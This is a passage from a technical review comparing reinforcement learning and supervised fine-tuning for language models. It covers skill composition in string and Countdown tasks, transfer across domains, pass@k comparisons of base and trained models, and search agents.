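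A small pilot tested the same idea on tool use, in which a model answers a request by calling software functions. It compared training on 300 examples that each needed one call with training on 300 that each needed several, such as looking up the weather in several cities. Training on single calls again transferred poorly to requests that needed several, while training on several calls worked for both kinds of request.

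This is weaker evidence about composition than it looks, because weather lookups for different cities do not depend on one another. The task mainly requires the model to list every necessary call, and a model that has been rewarded only for single calls may simply have learned to stop after one.

### Skills and routing

A model that combines skills must also select which earlier results to use at each step. Kong and colleagues call this routing and treat it as something to learn alongside the skills. In their version of the string task, the third function might receive only the first function's output, or the first two outputs joined. They use 24 functions and 10 routing mechanisms.

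A model trained on worked solutions may not learn individual skills separately from how results pass between them. For example, if every solution that doubles the letters of a string passes the result straight to the function that alternates upper and lower case, the model could learn the pair as a single fixed routine. Kong and colleagues prove three results about when training can separate the parts and reuse them.

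The hidden-support result concerns supervised examples that show only some of the valid solutions to each problem. A learner can't tell from these examples alone whether other valid solutions exist, however many examples it gets. If only the missing solutions would show that the doubling and the case change are separate operations, the learner can't work that out from the examples alone. A language model may still separate them, because pretraining may already have given it a tendency to treat named functions as separate.

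The enrichment result describes how rewards can help. Suppose a model reuses an earlier result in 10% of its attempts at a problem, and that these attempts succeed 40% of the time, compared with 10% for the others. About 31% of the successful attempts then reuse the result, so training on them makes reuse more common. This requires the base model to reuse the result occasionally already. The same calculation applies to RFT, which also trains on successful attempts, so it can't explain why reinforcement learning would generalise better than RFT.

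The local-witness result gives a condition for combining familiar skills in a new problem. Roughly, training must have included an example of every junction between skills that the problem needs, but need not have included the whole combination. For example, if a model has learned to delete vowels and then double letters, and separately to double letters and then alternate their case, a chain of all three contains no new junction. The theorem assumes that the model has learned each junction correctly and gives no success rate, so small errors can still add up over a long chain.

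On this account, practising a skill alone has an obvious weakness, because it never shows the model any junctions.

### Leaving skills out of one stage or the other

To test this, Kong and colleagues removed eight of the 24 functions from reinforcement learning, along with every problem that used them. The supervised examples still included all 24. Accuracy on problems with the eight functions fell at every length tested. Adding the eight back as single-function problems recovered some of the lost accuracy but helped little on longer problems. Adding them back in problems that combined functions recovered much more. The ranking of these setups stayed the same when the researchers extended the runs to 1,000 steps.

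Removing a routing mechanism had a similar effect. In that case, short combinations restored performance better than long ones, perhaps because the routing's effect is easier to see when fewer other steps surround it.

Kong and colleagues take the removal of the eight functions as evidence that basic knowledge is essential for reinforcement learning. But the model had already met these functions in its supervised examples, so the experiment mostly tests whether rewards need to cover a skill the model has already seen. The finding is also compatible with the result from Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions that had never appeared in reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues had no comparison model that practised combining those particular functions, so their model might also have done better with such practice.

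Another experiment tests whether a skill must be present beforehand. Here, the supervised examples left out four functions, while reinforcement learning covered all 24.

| Supervised examples | Stage | New two-function problems | New three-function problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | Before reinforcement learning | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| All functions | After | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Four functions missing | Before reinforcement learning | 0.24 | 0.15 |
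| Four functions missing | After | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Reinforcement learning did not make up for the missing functions, and the gap between the two models widened. If the test problems use all 24 functions equally often, about 42% of the three-function problems contain at least one of the missing four. A model that failed all of these and matched the better model on the rest would score 0.32. The weaker model scored only slightly higher, at 0.36, so reinforcement learning may have taught it very little about the functions it lacked. This is good evidence for at least the weak form of claim 1, that learning without the basic skills is very inefficient.

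Kong and colleagues found that fine-tuning on combinations of two and three functions led to better results on new problems than fine-tuning on single functions, and even to better results on single functions. In a related test, they used only three-function problems in both stages, and the model still learned to apply functions singly. Much of this came from reinforcement learning, which reportedly improved results by 43.7% over supervised training alone.

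They also varied how much the combinations in the two stages overlapped. The model did worst on new combinations when the supervised examples included every combination used in reinforcement learning, and best when the stages shared none. Overlap made almost no difference on familiar combinations. It probably hurts on new ones because, when a model has already studied a problem, its attempts are often all correct, which leaves GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. Keeping the stages separate may also have exposed the model to more combinations in total, which could account for some of the benefit.

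Kong and colleagues therefore recommend training first on supervised examples that include every skill in some combination, then rewarding combinations that those examples left out. They also looked for signs of recombination in released models by labelling the steps in answers from Qwen3-4B and a later version trained to reason at length. The later version's answers contained more distinct pairs and triples of steps. This fits their account, but longer answers could produce the same difference.

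### Some combinations are harder than others

Some combinations of skills are harder to learn than others, even when training covers every skill and rewards combining them. Park and colleagues studied this with the Countdown number puzzle, where the basic skills are the four arithmetic operations. Any pretrained model has practised these, so the difficulty lies mainly in choosing and arranging them.

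One study trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers, selected so that each type of expression appeared about equally often. Ordinary Countdown collections contain far more addition and subtraction, because multiplication and division often produce results outside the permitted range. A model can therefore score well on average on these collections without learning the harder types of expression.

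After training, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could often find the longer combinations needed for five-number puzzles, but not reliably. It solved 68% of these puzzles at least once in 32 attempts, up from 2% before training, but only 13% on every attempt. Its average accuracy on them was 36%, compared with 82% on four-number puzzles.

To test the model on new arrangements without adding length, Park and colleagues removed A/B + C from training, along with 14 four-number expressions that contain it or reduce to it. They then gave the model 1,024 attempts at each test puzzle. The rates of correct use below are calculated from their counts for puzzles built from some of the removed expressions.

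| Expression left out of training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 1.2% | 55% |
| A/B + C/D | 0.2% | 70% |
| A × B + C/D | 0.3% | 64% |
| A/(B/C + D) | 0% | 4% |
| (A/B + C) × D | 0.04% | 1.4% |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0% | 0.2% |

The model learned to use several arrangements that it had never practised with rewards. It did best when it could work out two simple parts and add them. It rarely used A/B + C as part of a multiplication or division, even though it had learned to use that expression alone. Some puzzles may have other solutions, so a low rate of use does not always mean that the model failed the puzzle.

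When trained on the full set of expressions, the models learned balanced expressions first and remained better at them. For four-number expressions whose main operation is division, the smallest model was correct 88% of the time when the numbers split into two equal groups, 77% when the larger group came first and 61% when it came second, as in A/(B − C/D). The 7-billion-parameter model scored 91%, 83% and 80%.

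Park and colleagues attribute this to the need to plan ahead. To write A/(B − C/D), a model must commit to dividing A by something before writing the more complicated part. They tested this explanation by asking a model to put every operation before its numbers, as in div(add(1, 2), 3), so that it had to plan ahead for both groups. Most of the difference between larger-first and larger-second expressions disappeared, which supports their explanation, although equal groups remained easier.

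Supervised fine-tuning changed the order of learning. On four-number puzzles, a model that imitated correct answers became fairly reliable earliest on expressions whose second group was larger, and latest on those with equal groups. Difficulty therefore depends on the training method as well as the puzzle. The comparison used one run, and the supervised model did not write out its reasoning.

The choice of training puzzles could determine whether the smallest model learned at all. In three runs with only three-number puzzles, it never earned more than a small reward for formatting its answers correctly. All three runs with only four-number puzzles succeeded. This is surprising, because before these runs the model could solve 42% of three-number puzzles within 32 attempts and almost no four-number ones.

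This result suggests that training should not always start with the easiest combinations. However, there are 96 types of expression with four numbers and only 18 with three, so variety may have mattered as much as difficulty. In other runs that used a random selection of expression types, one run out of three succeeded with 30% of the types, and all three succeeded with 50%.

The same preference may also appear in formal mathematics. Among proofs that split into two parts, those with a longer second part made up 35% of the fine-tuning data for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a theorem-proving model, but 29% of its output after reinforcement learning on a sample of the same problems. The shift could have happened before reinforcement learning, since this compares the final model with its fine-tuning data and not with the model just before that stage.

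### Why combined practice seemed to fail in one study

The experiments on recall and reading appear to contradict the case for combined practice. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025; since retitled *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*) found that reinforcement learning added little after supervised training on the combined task but a great deal after training on the separate skills. Kong and colleagues, by contrast, found that it added a great deal after supervised training on combinations of skills.

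Overlap between the two training stages probably explains some of this. Cheng and colleagues divided one pool of combined questions between supervised training and reinforcement learning. The questions differed, but both stages probably used many of the same sequences of relations, such as "boss" followed by "pet". A model that had memorised those sequences would have had little left to learn from the rewards. This setup resembles the one that worked worst with the string functions. A fairer test would reserve some sequences for reinforcement learning alone.

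The two studies also use different tests. Kong and colleagues test new combinations of functions that the supervised examples already covered. Cheng and colleagues' closest equivalent is a test on new sequences of familiar relations, where the two approaches scored almost the same. Practising skills separately was clearly better on unseen relations, and the broader reading skill probably accounts for much of that advantage.

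The two models scored almost the same on new sequences overall, but their results differed by length. The model that began with the combined task was slightly ahead on sequences of two relations, at 77.6% against 75.2%, while the model that began with separate skills led by 66.7% to 46.7% on sequences of five. Only about 5% of the training questions had five relations. Combined training may have encouraged the model to memorise the common short sequences, which is a point in favour of teaching recall and reading separately.

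But recall and reading were not single operations, since practice on each already involved chains of relations. In Kong and colleagues' terms, the model had learned much of the routing as well as the skills before reinforcement learning began. So the study supports teaching two substantial abilities before combining them, which is different from drilling each operation alone.

When Cheng and colleagues added a round of reinforcement learning on the separate abilities, recall and reading, before the round on combined questions, the final scores barely changed. Combined practice was essential, but once the model had learned the separate abilities, as few as 50 combined examples produced a significant gain, whether through supervised training or reinforcement learning.

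A developer therefore has good reason to make sure the base model has every necessary skill, but no general reason to teach each one separately. Worked solutions to combined tasks can teach both the skills and how to combine them, provided the solutions are varied enough to discourage memorisation. If such solutions are scarce, the developer can teach the skills separately, as long as reinforcement learning then rewards the model for tasks that combine them.

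## Transfer to other tasks and domains in larger models

The experiments described so far used tasks that researchers built around a short list of skills. Claims 3 and 4 are that supervised training generalises less well and that the gains from reinforcement learning carry over to unfamiliar problems. Both would matter more if they also held for larger models on less artificial tasks.

### A card game with a changed rule

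The best-known comparison, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts both text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model must combine four cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test, and the prompt always states the rule. With the cards 1, 3, king and 6, for example, (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) works under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different expression, such as 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3. In the other task, the model follows street directions, answering with compass directions in training and with "left" and "right" in the test.

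After an initial round of SFT, the researchers continued training with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the percentage of card problems solved or navigation steps correct under the changed rules.

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
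| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores by 3 to 11 points, while SFT lowered them by 6 to 80, so most of the gap comes from SFT's losses. The gain from reinforcement learning was much larger when only the scenery changed. Training on New York routes with reinforcement learning raised the success rate in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

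The gains also depended on the number of rounds of feedback. In each round, a checker gave feedback on the model's answer, and the model could then try again. With ten rounds, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the text version of the card game under the new rule by about six points, compared with half a point with one round.

This generalisation differs from the one in the string experiment because the new rule did not require the model to combine skills in a new way. The model already knew arithmetic and only had to keep reading the rule in the prompt. The king was always worth 10 in training, so a model could imitate every example perfectly while ignoring the rule. The model could also earn rewards without reading the rule, so reinforcement learning may have done better mainly because it disturbed an existing ability less.

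If so, changing the training examples should help SFT. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of SFT's apparent failure to generalize to the use of fixed instructions in training. When they varied the instructions, SFT models handled new ones well, and adding worked reasoning to the examples helped the models with harder problems. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks.

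### New ability or repaired damage?

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the card and navigation experiments in text and tested the models throughout training. In the card game, Llama's accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 during SFT and then fell, while its performance under the familiar rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning from a later checkpoint recovered accuracy lost during SFT but never raised it above the earlier peak. The pattern was similar for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and for a third task, in which models learned to find the rank of a matrix and were then tested on determinants.

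On this evidence, some of the advantage that Chu and colleagues found for reinforcement learning comes from recovering accuracy lost by training past the peak. But the peak can be identified only in hindsight. Between checkpoints 100 and 150, Llama's accuracy under the new rule moved between 15.0% and 17.5%, a difference of about six problems out of 234, so the choice of best checkpoint is probably partly due to luck. A developer without the OOD test could not have found it, because the loss on familiar problems did not show when accuracy under the new rule would start to fall. Jin and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning is useful in practice because it saves the developer from having to find the right time to stop.

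### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training on mathematics helps elsewhere. They define a transferability index. For each group of benchmarks, they calculate the average relative gain over the base model:

ΔR = mean of (R_model − R_base) / R_base

The index is this gain divided by the gain in mathematics, multiplied by 100. If mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and programming scores by 20%, the index for programming is 40. A negative index means the other scores fell while mathematics scores rose.

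In a survey of more than 20 public models, those trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than those trained with SFT. The SFT models often had negative indices on tasks that need little reasoning. The models also differ in their training data and base models, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the training method.

A controlled experiment trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on the same mathematics problems. The SFT model imitated correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, while the other model learned with GRPO from the final answers alone. The table shows average scores in percent. "Other reasoning" covers science, programming, planning and medicine, and "non-reasoning" includes conversation and following instructions.

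| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper reports an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks, but the four underlying scores average 51.0. Its indices for this group, 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for SFT, do not match the scores either. Recalculating gives about 84 and 86, so the index shows no advantage for reinforcement learning here. The index is also fragile, because most of the relative gain comes from one planning test on which the base model scored only 10.7%.

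The six-point lead in the average comes mostly from programming. The difference is clearer on non-reasoning tasks, where the SFT model scored less than half as high as the base model. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's token probabilities much less than SFT did, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning preserves the model's existing abilities.

### How far better supervised training closes the gap

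Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced this weak transfer with the same base model and one pass through 20,480 worked solutions. When they trained for eight passes instead, accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 37.5% to 14.8% within 20 steps but reached 55.1% by the end. The score on an instruction-following test fell from 64.2% to 36.1% and ended at 68.9%. A short SFT run can therefore end when scores on other tasks are near their lowest.

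Jin and colleagues found the reverse curve, with OOD accuracy rising early and then falling. The difference probably comes from the tests. In the card game, the new rule contradicts the training rule, so learning the training rule more thoroughly hurts OOD accuracy. Programming problems don't contradict what the model learned from mathematics, and long solutions also demonstrate habits that are useful in both, such as checking a result.

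The quality of the solutions mattered a great deal. When Ren and colleagues kept the same questions but used short human-written solutions of mixed quality, the programming score dropped to 20.4%. Training on long solutions to Countdown puzzles raised the programming score to 43.8% and accuracy on MATH-500 from 77.8% to 91.5%. Yuan and colleagues had found that skills transferred from strings to Countdown after reinforcement learning, but evidently skills learned by imitation can also transfer from a narrow puzzle to other tasks. However, after training on long mathematical solutions, the model complied with 53.7% of harmful requests in a safety test, up from 20.0%.

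Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, and SFT scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks. They warn against treating this as a general ranking because the two methods used different amounts of computation. GRPO's score also seems to depend heavily on the set-up. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, GRPO reached 19.7% in Ren and colleagues' best run and 55.7% in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, although both started from the same base model.

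The amount of data also confounds comparisons between reinforcement learning and SFT, because reinforcement learning usually draws many attempts at each problem, while SFT may see only one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve tasks from other areas. Reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per problem, raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse than reinforcement learning, but matched it when trained on the same number of attempts, about 138,000, of which about 98,000 had wrong final answers. SFT did even better when 90% of the attempts came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model.

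So the best supervised data came mostly from reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a model can gain the benefits by imitating another model's suitable answers, but not that a developer could have skipped reinforcement learning.

Some of the measured transfer may also be due to answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training in Hou and colleagues' tests but 34.8% in Ren and colleagues' tests. After SFT on a larger model's solutions, it scored 1.1% in Hou and colleagues' tests, much worse than guessing. A failure to learn would not explain such a low score, so the test software probably could not find the model's answers.

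Other results from 2026 still favour reinforcement learning. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) compares the methods on visual reasoning, using the same starting model and data. On unfamiliar tasks, reinforcement learning scored 0.377 and SFT scored 0.328. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a model trained to find mathematical counterexamples improved on standard mathematics benchmarks only after the reinforcement learning stage. SFT can generalise about as well under good conditions, which include having many varied solutions to train on, often from a stronger model.

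### Common and rare domains

If reinforcement learning teaches a general habit of combining skills, training in one domain should improve performance in another where the model already has the basic skills. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in larger models in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 automatically checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time.

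Models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science when the rewards came from other domains, but improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they were trained on them directly. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that this is because pretraining included far more of the first three domains. In a similar example from *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games barely improved at games but improved by 21.8% at algebra.

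This fits the recipe well. Practice on logic puzzles might teach a model to work in steps and check them. That habit would help with algebra because the model already knows the algebraic operations, but it would be of little use in a domain whose operations the model doesn't know.

But Cheng, Hao and colleagues did not measure how much of each domain the pretraining data contained, so even the correlation rests on a reasonable guess about the data. Difficulty could also explain the results, because within mathematics and programming, easier benchmarks gained more from training on other domains than harder ones did, and the tasks with the lowest starting scores gained almost nothing. Similarity between domains could matter too. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (*Breaking Barriers*, 2025) found that gains from reinforcement learning transfer inconsistently and can vanish when the new domain requires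 a different pattern of reasoning.

It is also unclear what direct practice taught the models in the rarer domains. Cheng, Hao and colleagues think reinforcement learning probably taught new skills there. On logic-grid puzzles, both trained models could solve problems that their base models could not, while on AIME the smaller base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts. If reinforcement learning supplied missing basic skills, this would count against the strong form of claim 1. But the base models may already have been able to read a clue and rule out an option, and have needed practice only in chaining these steps.

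Varying the amount of each domain in pretraining could help distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and colleagues did this with problems set in zoos and schools and found that prior exposure to a setting affects transfer, but their models had only 100 million parameters.

### What bears on the order of training

Most of these comparisons hold pretraining fixed and change only what follows. They are evidence about claim 3, the choice between reinforcement learning and SFT as a second stage, but they fit many accounts of what the first stage should teach equally well. Results from varying how capable the model is when reinforcement learning begins are more relevant to that question.

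When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, every reinforcement learning run on the card game failed. The model wrote long, rambling answers from which the checker could not extract a solution. Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved Llama's OOD accuracy only if it began between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of familiar problems. So reinforcement learning depends on earlier training, but here the model already knew the arithmetic and mainly lacked the right answer format and familiarity with the task. Too much SFT was also harmful, and Chu and colleagues could not restore OOD performance with reinforcement learning when they started from a heavily over-trained checkpoint.

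A high score before reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a good starting point either. *PriFT* (2026) compares several kinds of SFT and reports that one of them produced a stronger model than standard SFT, but that this model gained less from the reinforcement learning that followed, especially at pass@16.

The best evidence about missing competence comes from Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. They gave instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models a network of ten yes-or-no variables and asked for a probability after an observation, after an intervention or in a hypothetical alternative. They trained each model on one kind of question and tested it on all three. Reinforcement learning transferred better than SFT to the other kinds of question in models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, but not in those with 3 billion.

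The smallest model at first tried to calculate the probabilities step by step but rarely succeeded. After reinforcement learning, it usually guessed instead. Rewards had discouraged the procedure it needed to learn. On the hypothetical questions, Lu and colleagues saw no model attempt the standard method before or after training. Reinforcement learning also did no better than SFT when they trained and tested models on those questions.

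This supports the weak form of claim 1 on a task not designed around separately taught skills. The comparison with SFT is less fair, because the main SFT models learned to answer without reasoning. Model size is also a crude stand-in for basic skills, since larger models differ in many other ways.

Like reinforcement learning, training on long solutions requires a capable base model. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of different sizes on the same long solutions, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 77.8% to 95.1%, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model's fell from 58.9% to 56.2%. A developer therefore has reason to strengthen the base model whichever method comes next.

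## What measurements of released models show

Researchers can also compare a released model trained with reinforcement learning to its base model, giving both the same problems and the same number of attempts. Most of the evidence that RLVR only amplifies existing abilities comes from these comparisons. They use real models and well-known benchmarks, but the researchers usually don't know what the base model learned in pretraining.

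### Base models that catch up

In the best-known comparison, Yue and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, against versions that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning and no SFT. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K's grade-school problems to the 2024 AIME. For programming and visual reasoning, the baseline models already had some fine-tuning. The prompts contained no worked examples, and each model got up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

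The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Even trained models that began nearly 30 points ahead eventually fell behind. On AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

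These results count against claim 2, that reinforcement learning produces abilities the base model lacked, but not against claim 1. If RLVR only amplifies abilities the base model already has, a developer can raise the limit on what the model can do only through some other kind of training. The final model therefore depends on the base model at least as much under the amplification view as under the two-stage recipe.

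Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would find the right one about 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning in the base model's rarest successes. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Six problems is a small sample, but the curves also crossed in programming, where lucky guesses are rare.

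Their argument that the trained model's solutions already exist in the base model is weaker. It rests on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over tokens. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers. But the average can hide a rare decision. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of one in 10,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1%, although it makes the whole answer 10,000 times less likely.

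### Benchmarks with no room to improve

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) point out in *MATH-Beyond* that many base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME within 1,024 attempts. A model trained with reinforcement learning can therefore hardly outperform its base model on these benchmarks when k, the number of attempts, is large. Yuan and colleagues made a similar objection to the evidence from Yue and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues found gains at pass@128 only on problems that pretraining had not already covered.

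Mayilvahanan and colleagues built *MATH-Beyond* to avoid the ceiling effect. They filtered 53,682 problems down to 181 that at least one tested model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, including 41 that no base model had solved. For each problem, at least one stronger model reached the reference answer, so wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain the failures. They also corrected for faulty grading, such as software that reads a model's first boxed answer and ignores its later correction. Several released models trained with reinforcement learning still did poorly with 1,024 attempts.

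One of them is the model from *ProRL*, in which Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues (2025) argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Their evidence for expansion comes from a different kind of task, two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, on which the base model did poorly (*RL Grokking Recipe*, 2025). The two findings are compatible, because long training may extend a model's range on unfamiliar puzzles without doing much for hard competition mathematics, which pretraining has usually covered heavily.

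*RL Grokking Recipe* also reports a clearer case. On a family of puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS, an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles. If the starting model failed 128 times on each of those 100 puzzles, its average success rate was below about one in 4,300. Amplification in the narrow sense can't easily explain this change. The result supports claim 2, but it doesn't show which basic skills the model already had for solving the puzzles.

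An average can also hide gains that losses cancel out. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the same mathematics problems. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts has a pass@256 of practically 1, so further training on it can't raise that score but can make the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number became unsolvable.

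Counts of newly solved and newly lost problems need a control for chance. Suppose a model solves a problem on average once in 500 attempts, both before and after training. With 256 attempts at each stage, the problem will look newly solved 24% of the time and newly lost another 24% of the time.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO learns nothing from groups of attempts that all fail, so this method must work by moving the model away from its wrong answers. This qualifies the weak form of claim 1, because a model can apparently learn something useful from a problem before it first solves it.

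### How little separates the two models

Two studies from late 2026 compare a base model with its trained version more directly. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during 600 steps of GRPO. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained one autoencoder on data from all stages of training and then kept it fixed, so they could follow the same feature throughout.

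The features that grew most were for arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and the markers around formulas. The share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 53%. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to follow the format to be marked correct, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when they did not. Boosting the same features in the starting model, without training it, produced similar scores. This short run therefore mostly taught the model how to present an answer.

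With another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong under greedy decoding and the trained model got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, which fits amplification. But it solved them on 23.5% of single attempts on average, so the result provides little evidence about problems on which a base model nearly always fails.

Longer training improved more than the format of the answers. The short run had stalled because its learning rate was falling, and 2,000 more steps at a constant rate raised the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. The scores are consistent with a test of about 120 problems, so the gain would be about 13 problems, and some of it could be luck. The researchers also found a set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Switching them off in the trained model cut its GSM8K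 accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%. Boosting them in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added, so the improvement in arithmetic was harder to copy than the improvement in format.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained with GRPO, using 120 AIME problems. They also tested a hybrid that generated answers with the base model but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The hybrid's pass@1 was 18.4%, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one, so it recovered about 90% of the gain from training.

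Replacing 4% of a long answer still involves many changes. On the hardest problems that the hybrid solved, successful answers contained about 240 replacements each, three quarters of which were ordinary changes of wording. But forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. Rules that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of position, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, made the base model worse.

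Making the base model favour its own most probable answers gave no consistent gain on AIME either. This rules out the simplest account of RLVR, in which training only makes the model's most probable answers more probable. RLVR could still work by amplification, because it rewards correct answers, which need not be the most probable ones.

A separate run with more attempts gave these scores, in percent:

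| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

The trained model loses its lead over the base model by 256 attempts, as in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues. The hybrid still leads the trained model by about 6 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0), though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. So the trained model's own pass@256 can understate how useful its choices are. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say this does not show that reinforcement learning creates new lines of reasoning.

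The base model writes the other 96% of tokens itself, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning builds on existing skills. Whether the way it combines those skills is new remains unclear from this figure, because a new combination might also change only a few tokens. In the string task, for instance, choosing which function to apply next takes up a small part of the answer.

### Agents that search for information

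What an agent can do depends on how many attempts it gets and how many rounds of interaction each attempt allows. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures PASS@(k,T), the probability of at least one success in k attempts with at most T rounds each. The agent, built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers questions by searching a set of ten paragraphs. Comparison questions need two independent searches, while bridge questions need a second search that depends on the result of the first. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who the director is.

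They trained the agent with GRPO on 200 questions of these two kinds and used mathematics problems, without search, as a control. The table shows how many of 100 problems of each kind the agent solved within 64 attempts. On the questions, it could use up to five rounds of search.

| Problems | Before training | After training | Newly solved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
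| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what the agent can do on bridge questions but mainly has the effect earlier work predicts on simpler tasks. They infer this from how scores changed at different numbers of attempts. On bridge questions, accuracy with one attempt fell from 36.3% to 33.5%, while the score with 64 attempts rose, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. On comparison questions, accuracy with one attempt rose from 18.6% to 27.8%, a gain in efficiency.

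But the counts of newly solved problems are small and the same for both kinds of question. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. The gain on bridge questions also doesn't depend on chaining searches. Within 64 attempts, training raised the score from 67% to 71% with one round of search, and from 3% to 9% with none. On comparison questions, training seems to have improved efficiency mainly by stopping extra rounds of search from doing harm. With two rounds instead of five, the untrained agent scored 31.6% on a single attempt, slightly more than the trained one.

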